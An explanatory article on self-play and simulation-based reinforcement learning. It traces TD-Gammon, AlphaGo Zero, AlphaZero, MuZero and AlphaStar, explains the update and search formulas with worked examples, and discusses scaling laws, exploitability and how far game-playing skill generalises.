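# Self-play and simulation-based learning: how it produces superhuman skill, and how far that skill carries beyond training

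## What are self-play and simulation-based learning?

In simulation-based learning, an AI system practises in a simulator, a program that computes what happens after each action, instead of in the real world. Self-play is a form of this for games and other contests, in which the system plays against or alongside copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) also count past versions as copies in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. Programmers first tried self-play on checkers in the 1950s. It has since produced superhuman players of backgammon, chess and Go. Engineers now also train robots in simulators.

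### Reinforcement learning, with backgammon as the example

Both methods rest on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Supervised learning, the more familiar alternative, needs the correct answer for every example, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find good actions by trying them.

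Backgammon can illustrate these terms. Two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins, and the win counts double (a "gammon") if the loser has not yet taken any off.

For a program learning this game, the environment is everything it acts on and gets information from: the board, the dice, the rules and the opponent. Its observation is the current position and the roll. Its action is one of the legal ways to play that roll, of which there are about 20 on average. An episode is one complete game. The reward comes only at the end, for example one point for a win, two for a gammon, and minus the same amounts for a loss. The policy is the rule the program uses to choose an action based on its observation. The value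 of a position is the reward the program can expect from there onwards.

The main difficulty is that the reward comes late. A program that loses after sixty moves has only that one result from which to work out which moves were mistakes. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a method that starts learning before the result is known. Suppose the program estimates its chance of winning at 60% in one position and 52% a move later. The drop is some evidence that the earlier estimate was too high, so the program lowers it slightly. Each correction is small because the drop may only reflect a bad roll of the dice, and over thousands of games the luck averages out. At the end of the game, the program uses the real result in place of the next estimate, so its estimates become accurate first for the final positions and then for progressively earlier ones.

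In symbols, the rule for changing the program after each move is

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

The weights w are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and Y(t) is the network's estimate for the position at step t. The bracketed term is the surprise, the difference between two successive estimates. The gradient ∇Y(k) is the direction to shift the weights to raise the estimate for position k, and α keeps the shift small. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction goes. At 0 it applies only to the latest estimate, and at 1 it also applies at full strength to every earlier position in the game.

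A program with good value estimates can derive a policy from them with little extra work. It scores each position it could move to and plays the move that leads to the highest score.

### What the simulator adds, and what the copies add

Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials. Tesauro's backgammon program had played about 1.5 million games by 1993, which would take a person playing twenty games a day some 205 years. A computer can play simulated games far faster than people can play real ones because it has no physical dice or checkers to handle. If one computer is too slow, several can play at once and pool what they learn. A program can also return the board to any position instantly, whereas a robot that knocks over a cup needs someone to stand the cup up again.

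A simulator also lets beginners make mistakes without doing any harm. Tesauro's networks started from random play, and their first games lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game. A car that learned this way on real roads would crash many times. Tesauro also contrasted games with financial trading, where a learner may have only a fixed amount of historical data, while a simulated game can generate unlimited new experience.

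Self-play and simulation-based learning depend on someone being able to write the simulator. A backgammon simulator is easy to write and exact, because a simulated game of backgammon is a real game of backgammon. A simulated robot arm only approximates a real one, and the difference is called the reality gap.

A learner with a simulator still needs an opponent. Human opponents are slow, and a fixed program is usually too strong at first and too weak later. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a new network against a strong version of the Go program KataGo, but noted that a random beginner would lose nearly every game, making it very hard to start learning. They began with weaker versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the network improved. Self-play provides this progression automatically, because the opponent starts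 as a beginner and improves at the same pace as the learner. Each game also gives the learner experience from both sides of the board.

The drawback of playing against a copy is that it shares the learner's blind spots. If neither side ever finds how to exploit a bad habit, training does not penalise it. Tesauro saw this risk mainly in games without dice, where two copies may keep reaching the same few positions and settle on a very poor strategy that holds up against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice keep forcing players into positions they would not have chosen. The dice also help ensure that even games played with random moves eventually end, so the learner always receives some reward.

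### TD-Gammon

The forerunner was a checkers program at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II-Recent Progress*, he admitted that a later version still could not outplay checkers masters.

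TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, is the first clear case of self-play reaching the level of the best humans in a complex game. Tesauro could compare it with his earlier network, Neurogammon, which learned from a database of expert games and won the backgammon title at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned without expert games. It picked the moves for both sides and learned from the results by the rule above.

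In the first experiments, the network's only input was the number of checkers of each colour at each location on the board. Even so, within a few thousand games it learned to hit enemy checkers and avoid needless risks, and it picked up subtler ideas after some tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played about as well as Neurogammon, which Tesauro described as a strong intermediate level in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*.

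The versions that went on to face champions were not purely self-taught, a detail that summaries of TD-Gammon often lose. Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-crafted features to the input, numbers that describe things an expert would look for, such as the strength of a blockade. From version 2.0 he also added a short search, a look ahead at the opponent's possible rolls and replies before choosing a move. The gap to the best humans then closed quickly:

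| Version | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | lost by 1 point over 40 games |

A one-point margin over forty games does not show which player was better, because a single gammon at doubled stakes moves the score by four points. Expert analysis of the moves is better evidence. Robertie estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top-ranked players, analysed dozens of its games and concluded that its judgement of positions was far better than his own, though he still claimed an edge in small technical areas.

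TD-Gammon also changed how people play. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, nearly every expert of the previous thirty years had "slotted", moving a single checker to a useful but exposed point and hoping the opponent would miss it. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost checkers higher. In 1992 Robertie published the program's analysis, a "rollout", in which a program plays a position out thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. A few top players tried the split in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play, though by 2006 it had returned for a 2-1. Because TD-Gammon played out the positions itself, the rollout is somewhat circular evidence for its choice, and the tournament results are more independent support.

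Tesauro found that the program's value estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, though master-level choices often depend on much smaller differences. The program could still choose good moves because the positions it compares on any one turn are very similar, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and ranks them correctly.

TD-Gammon was weaker at using the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes during a game. Tesauro had left the cube out of the training games and added a theoretical formula for it afterwards. In 1993 Robertie found only two faults in the program's play, its doubling and its technical errors in the endgame. In a 100-game exhibition in 1998, a later version lost by 8 points overall, having lost 32 points on a single bad double. Its choice of moves kept improving with more training and deeper search. *Programming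 backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) rates TD-Gammon with a shallow search above the best human players and reports that at least two other neural-network programs also appeared to be superhuman.

### "Superhuman" and "narrow"

A superhuman system is better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. Samuel's checkers player was better than Samuel, but it was not superhuman. The conditions include the rules of the game. TD-Gammon, for example, was relatively weaker at backgammon with the doubling cube than without it.

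Whether KataGo is superhuman also depends on how much computation it uses per move, which the user can set. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues studied it, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They estimated that the network without search was comparable to a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits (roughly, steps of search) per move, the same network was already much stronger than the best humans.

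In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan and Togelius (2019) reviewed public claims about contests between humans and machines and concluded that no completely fair comparison exists. They also warned that researchers and the press are liable to exaggerate the results. That seems right, but the word "superhuman" can still be useful if a claim names the opponents, the rules and the computing budget, because other people can then check it.

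A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. TD-Gammon's inputs describe a backgammon board and its four outputs are the chances of each side winning normally or with a gammon, so it cannot take a chess position as input. The learning method is much less specialized, and by 1995 other researchers had reported encouraging results with it in chess, Go and Othello, though each had to train a new system. Tesauro also acknowledged the limits of games as a setting. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* quotes him calling games a "nice, convenient test domain" that offers "closed or trivial problems".

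### Four meanings of "generalises"

A system generalises when it keeps performing well in conditions that were not in its training. People use the word for at least four different achievements, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion about game-playing AI.

The most modest form of generalization is handling new situations within the same task. Backgammon has more than 10^20 possible positions, and TD-Gammon's 1.5 million training games, at normal length, would contain roughly a hundred million of them, or about one in a trillion. TD-Gammon therefore mostly played from positions it had never seen, and it played them well. Generalization is harder when the environment changes as well as the position, as when a program trained in one set of mazes has to find its way through another. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*,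 treat overfitting as the main danger in such cases. An overfitted policy fits its training environments so closely that it fails in others.

A system that does well against ordinary opponents, who simply try to play well, may still lose to one that studies it and looks for positions it misjudges, however odd the moves needed to reach them. Exploitability measures how much a policy can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it.

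Skills learned in a simulator may also have to work in the physical world. This is easy for a board game, since a person can read out the dice and move the checkers, but it is the main difficulty for a robot. Tesauro noted in 1995 that applications such as motor control might lose the advantage of a fully simulated environment, and he suggested starting with tasks that a computer could simulate almost completely, such as some kinds of robot navigation.

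In the most ambitious sense, skill carries beyond training when it transfers to different tasks. A person who plays backgammon well can apply some of their judgement to another game of dice and risk, but none of TD-Gammon's skill transfers to other games.

Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in another, and KataGo is the clearest example. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nearly every game soon reaches one that KataGo has never encountered. It still plays better than any human professional, so it generalises very well in the first sense. Wang and colleagues then trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The opponent was otherwise weak at Go, and human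 amateurs could beat it. KataGo's developer later added examples of these attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly tuned attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits per move.

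## How can a system become better than the people who built it?

TD-Gammon matched the best backgammon players in the early 1990s through self-play, but early programs that learned Go the same way reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, changed this. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

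One of AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through self-play. The program's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and, after three days of training, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

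AlphaGo Zero improves through a loop. A neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead and usually finds better ones, and the network learns to suggest those instead. The next search starts from the improved suggestions and finds even better moves.

### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the current board position and the seven before it. It outputs a probability p for every move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is. The probabilities are already a policy, since the program could play the most probable move, but it uses them as the starting point for a search instead.

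The search builds a tree of possible continuations. The root is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. Go has too many continuations to follow them all, so the program adds one position at a time, in a step called a "simulation". Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. The program then goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new evaluation in the move's average value. An evaluation that is good for one player counts as equally bad for the other.

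This technique is called Monte Carlo tree search, after the casino, because older programs judged a new position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero instead uses the network's estimate of the position's value.

At each position in the tree, the program has to decide which move to follow next. It picks the move a with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

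Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, or 0 if the search has not tried it. P(a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position as a whole, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for exploring. It is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks each time the search visits them, so a move can keep getting visits only if its average value stays high.

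### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network assigns priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Looking ahead would show that A is worth 0.1, B 0.4 and C 0.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, these values stay fixed and c is 1. N starts at 1 because the network has already evaluated the position itself.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Visits so far (A, B, C) |
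|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.22 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.24 | A | 3, 3, 0 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.26 | B | 3, 4, 0 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.28 | B | 3, 5, 0 |

In simulation 2, for example, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 2, or 0.52. B has no visits yet, so it scores 0 + 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. The search follows A again, which lowers A's bonus enough for B to get its first visit in simulation 3. That visit reveals B's higher value, and B receives most of the visits from then on.

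After eight simulations, B has 62.5% of the visits and A has 37.5%, although the network had given A twice as much weight as B. With the same fixed values, B would have over 90% of the visits after 800 simulations. In a real search, the values also change because each average includes positions further and further ahead.

AlphaGo Zero chooses its move by these visit counts. They are a safer guide than the average values, because a rarely visited move can have a high average from one mistaken evaluation, while a move collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a mathematical reason why the counts improve on the network's prior probabilities. The shares of visits across the moves approximately maximise expected value minus a penalty for straying from those priors.

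### Training the network on the search's results

For every position in a self-play game, the program stores the search's visit shares, written π, and the eventual result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from the visit shares. In the example above, it starts at about 0.94 and would fall to its minimum of 0.66 if the network gave A 37.5% and B 62.5%. The last term discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting.

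Each correction is small, because the network has to fit thousands of positions at once. The new network then guides the next round of games. In AlphaGo Zero, it did so only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far.

The program needs variety in its games to find new ideas. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it picks moves at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited them. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, so the search may try even a move like C.

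### Why human skill is not the limit

Training a network to predict experts' moves also trains it to reproduce their mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's two training targets do not depend on human judgment, because the rules determine who won each game and the search produces the visit counts. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe this as learning from the strongest player in the world, "AlphaGo itself". The search only has to be somewhat better than the current network, because training repeats the improvement many times.

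Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this by training a second network with the same architecture on human games. It predicted 54% of professional moves correctly, against 49% for the self-taught network, but it was the weaker player. The self-taught program overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. Playing well is a different skill from predicting what experts do and, unlike prediction, isn't limited by human ability.

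Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After a longer training run, the program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move. The network had learned much of what earlier searches had worked out, so even without search it nearly matched the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 and used a full search on 176 graphics processors (GPUs).

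The self-taught program also learned in an unusual order. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that were new to those professionals. It was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners study early.

Search relies on the same network's value estimates, so it does not remove the blind spots that come from a network playing against a copy of itself. KataGo, which uses a refined version of this method, misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones even when it searched.

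### What the designers still supply

"Without human knowledge" means without human knowledge of how to play Go well. The designers still gave AlphaGo Zero the complete rules. The search needs them to determine which moves are legal, work out the position after each move and score finished games. The designers also chose the reward, which depended only on winning or losing.

The builders also helped in less obvious ways. The network treats the board as a 19 × 19 image and uses an architecture that had already worked well for recognising pictures. The program also used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, which turns each training position into eight. Another algorithm tuned the search settings using a preliminary run.

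Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, cautioned at the time that the system might contain its programmers' implicit knowledge of how to build machines for problems like Go. He wanted tests in other domains. DeepMind soon ran some, though only in other board games. It later applied similar ideas to mathematical proofs with AlphaProof.

The designers' other contribution was an enormous amount of computation. AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations and about 0.4 seconds of search per move. If games averaged 200 moves, running the searches one after another would have taken over 12 years, so about 1,500 must have been running at any one time to finish in three days. Training the network took another 64 GPUs.

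### AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's results

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. When AlphaGo Zero later won their match 100–0, both programs had two hours of thinking time per game, as in the match against Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48, so AlphaGo Zero did not win by using more hardware during play.

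DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for about 40 days, and this version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used almost the same algorithm but started from human games and included hand-crafted features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero no longer used the symmetries of the Go board, which chess and shogi lack. It predicted the expected result rather than the chance of winning, to handle draws, and it updated a single network continuously instead of testing each new version. Nearly all its settings were the same for Go, chess and shogi.

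| System and game | Training | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days, 4.9 million games | AlphaGo Lee | 100, 0, 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master | 89, 0, 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours, 44 million games | Stockfish 8 | 28, 72, 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours, 24 million games | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours, 21 million games | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60, 0, 40 |

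AlphaZero's short training times depended on 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. During matches it used four TPUs and examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading chess program with hand-crafted evaluation rules. AlphaZero made up for the difference by searching moves that were far more promising.

The same method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

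### The dispute over the Stockfish match

Chess programmers, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions of the 2017 match. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which is little for so many threads. Both programs also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves to use on critical ones, an ability its developers had worked hard on. Romstad also pointed out that the version of Stockfish was a year old.

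DeepMind held a larger rematch for the version of the paper that *Science* published in December 2018. Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

The critics were right that the conditions mattered. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, counting draws as half a point, and 57% in the rematch. Its lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 50. But it still clearly beat Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human. The result is now historical, since Stockfish added a neural network in 2020 and has become much stronger.

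### MuZero: searching without being given the rules

AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator, which exists for chess but not for most real-world problems. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns a substitute for the simulator.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, rule out illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three. One part of its network turns the current board into a list of numbers called the "hidden state". Another part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. This lets MuZero search through hidden states instead of real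 positions.

MuZero trains its model only to predict the rewards, values and move probabilities that matter for choosing a move. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five moves of games MuZero has played. The model's hidden state therefore doesn't have to resemble a board, and it can leave out details that don't affect the decision.

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model of Go remained reliable in searches lasting ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than those in training. It was less reliable in Atari video games, where searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gains. MuZero still set a new record for average score across 57 of these games.

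MuZero learned "without the rules" only in the sense that it didn't use them when looking ahead. A program that implements the rules still ran the training games, determined the results and supplied the list of legal moves in the current position. MuZero's Atari record also took 20 billion frames of practice per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A learned model removes the need to write a simulator for the search, but the system still needs an environment where this much practice is feasible.

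### Is the search necessary?

MuZero's designers also tested how much search helps learning. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they compared MuZero with a version that had the same network size and amount of training but learned without search. This version used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each possible action and corrects its estimates using the rewards and estimates that follow. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned rapidly even with only six simulations per move.

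A recent result in Go shows that search is not indispensable. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero from random play, with no human games and no search. Like TD-Gammon, it corrects each estimate towards a later one. The target for the value of move a in position s is

Q(s, a) = r − Σ π(a′|s′) · [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)],

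where r is the reward, s′ is the next position and the sum runs over the opponent's possible replies a′. Here π is the program's own policy, which gives higher probabilities to moves with higher values. The minus sign in front of the sum is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The term with α encourages the program to keep trying a variety of moves.

A method like this can fail at the start, because the later estimates are then as random as the earlier ones. In Liu and Wang's first three attempts, the network ended up giving identical outputs and never recovered. In their next three, they trained it on the final results of games before switching to the rule above, and all three started successfully.

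QZero trained for five months on seven consumer GPUs, or roughly 25,000 GPU-hours. AlphaZero's Go training used about 170,000 TPU-hours for self-play alone, though the chips differ too much for an exact comparison.

QZero plays Go at the level of a strong amateur. Liu and Wang call its performance "comparable to that of AlphaGo", but they mean AlphaGo's network with the search switched off. QZero reached 5 dan on an online Go platform, which they estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They put AlphaGo's network at about 2,200 and top professionals at 3,600 to 3,800. QZero's success therefore does not show that a program can become superhuman at Go without search. It was still improving steadily when its five months of training ended, so how strong it could become is unknown. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches in Go with equal computation.

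### How playing strength grows with computation

Researchers have studied how much computation each improvement from the loop takes, mainly in small games, where it is practical to train many versions of AlphaZero.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program can play small boards perfectly, which gives a fixed standard for comparison. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Jones found that Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of the training computation. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about the same number of points, and that number is the same for different board sizes.

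Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game about getting five marbles in a row. They measured strength by a number γ, defined so that a player with strength γ₁ beats a player with strength γ₂ with probability γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). This strength follows a power law in the training computation C:

γ ∝ C^α, which is the same as Elo = 400 · α · log₁₀ C + a constant.

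If α were 1, for example, a program with twice the training computation of its opponent would win two games out of three. Strength also followed a power law in network size when training was long enough. Combining the two laws gives the best network size for a given amount of computation, so a developer can use small experiments to plan a large one.

Computation during play can also replace some computation during training. Jones found that a less trained network with a longer search can play as well as a better trained network with a shorter one, and that this trade-off is also predictable.

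These laws describe steady progress, but each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required. Jones's program needed a little under three hours on one GPU to learn nearly perfect Hex on a 9 × 9 board, and the time grew roughly exponentially with the size of the board. A program can surpass people at a large game with a feasible amount of compute even when perfect play is far out of reach. It is uncertain how far the exact laws extend beyond these games, which are much smaller than Go or chess.

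### Can people learn what the system has discovered?

TD-Gammon's rollouts changed how experts opened backgammon games, and Go professionals began to copy AlphaGo's moves. But copying a move is easier than understanding the idea behind it, and a neural network outputs moves without explanations.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to chess players. They searched the network's internal activity for concepts, meaning patterns that correspond to a particular way of playing. They kept those that seemed to go beyond existing human chess knowledge and that a learner could pick up from examples, then chose positions that illustrated each one especially well.

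Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions and studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four then did better on new positions. People therefore seem able to learn some of what AlphaZero found through self-play, even though they had not found it themselves. But four players are too few to estimate how large the benefit is, and solving more of these selected positions does not show that they would win more games.

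## In which games does self-play lead to strong play, and in which does it not?

Backgammon, chess, shogi and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that the right form of self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computation and memory. There is no such guarantee for games in which players need to cooperate, where self-play can produce a policy that plays very well with copies of itself but badly with everyone else.

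### What the theory promises

Let u(π, σ) be the average reward of a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses policy σ. A cautious player can judge each policy by its result against the opponent best suited to beat it, then choose the policy whose worst result is highest. That policy is the minimax solution. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the reward it guarantees, v, is also the lowest that a perfect opponent can hold the player to:

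v = max_π min_σ u(π, σ) = min_σ max_π u(π, σ).

In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, v is 0. A minimax player then never loses on average, even to an opponent who knows the policy in advance. If both players use minimax policies, neither can gain by switching, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee:

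exploitability(π) = v − min_σ u(π, σ).

A minimax policy has an exploitability of 0. But it may beat a weak opponent by less than it could, because it does not adapt to that opponent's mistakes.

### Rock-paper-scissors and fictitious play

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The minimax solution is to play each move a third of the time, which averages 0 against any opponent. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

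Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors always trains to beat its latest self. It starts with rock, learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so the learner appears to improve, but it repeats the same cycle forever. Every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids this by having the learner play the best response to the average of all its past moves. The table shows what happens if the learner starts with rock and repeats its last move whenever two responses are equally good.

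| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 32.5% | 35.1% | 32.4% | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 34.0% | 32.8% | 33.2% | 0.008 |

The learner still cycles through the three moves, but it stays on each one for longer and longer, and the overall frequency of each move approaches one third. Only this average strategy becomes hard to exploit, because the learner's next move is always a single predictable choice. A program that uses fictitious play therefore has to keep a record of its past play and choose moves at random with the average frequencies.

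Chess and Go do not require this kind of randomness, because both players see the whole board. Randomness matters when players move at the same time or hide information from each other. But in any of these games, a learner can cycle through the same strategies before it learns to play well.

### The spinning top

In most games that people play, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, some players are simply better than others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that all the policies for such a game can be pictured in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many policies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few policies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of mediocre play counter each other, and narrows again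 towards perfect play.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that these cycles can be enormous. Their proof imagines players who use their opening moves as a code to send each other an identity number. A rule fixed in advance determines which of the two numbers loses, and the player with that number loses on purpose. The rule can be chosen to produce any cycle. In Go, each player can place stones on their own half of the board in enough different orders to transmit about 1,000 bits, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. Nobody would play like this, but a learner that starts from random moves has no prior information that rules such policies out.

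The picture also explains why a learner may need several opponents. If its only opponent plays rock, it can win by switching to paper without becoming any more skilled. To beat rock, paper and scissors players alike, it would have to improve in some more general way. Czarnecki and colleagues formalized this as a theorem. They sort a game's policies into layers. The policies used in a Nash equilibrium form the top layer, those used in an equilibrium among the remaining policies form the next, and so on. If the training population contains every policy in one layer, any new policy that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer.

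They tested the idea on simplified versions of real games. For most of these games, they created about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of search programs, including some designed to lose, and recorded who beat whom. A simulated learner began with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. With small populations, the learner got stuck in cycles. With populations above a critical size, it reached the strongest players in almost every experiment.

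This is reasonable evidence for the general shape, although the games were small (Go, for example, on a 3 × 3 board) and the sample of players may not be representative. The theory is less useful for planning, because nobody can calculate a large game's critical population size without exploring the whole game. It does suggest that some systems succeed with a simple set of opponents because search and imitation of human players start the learner at a high level of skill, where there are fewer cycles to get stuck in.

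### Leagues and past selves: AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players build bases and armies on a map that they can only partly see. DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, first learned to imitate human players and then trained in a "league" designed to prevent cycling. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes its three kinds of player:

- Main agents train mostly against past versions of themselves, and meet the opponents they find hardest most often.
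- Main exploiters train only to find weaknesses in the latest main agent.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole history of the league.

The exploiters are there to punish habits that a copy of the main agent would never punish, so they do not need to be good all-round players. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the league periodically resets them to the version trained to imitate humans, which keeps their attacks varied.

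AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server and reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races (DeepMind, 2019). It was not superhuman, however. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* noted that it could not beat the very best players. To make the contest fairer, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to a camera view of the map, like the one humans use, and to at most 22 non-duplicated actions every five seconds, according to Packt Hub. A professional player approved these conditions.

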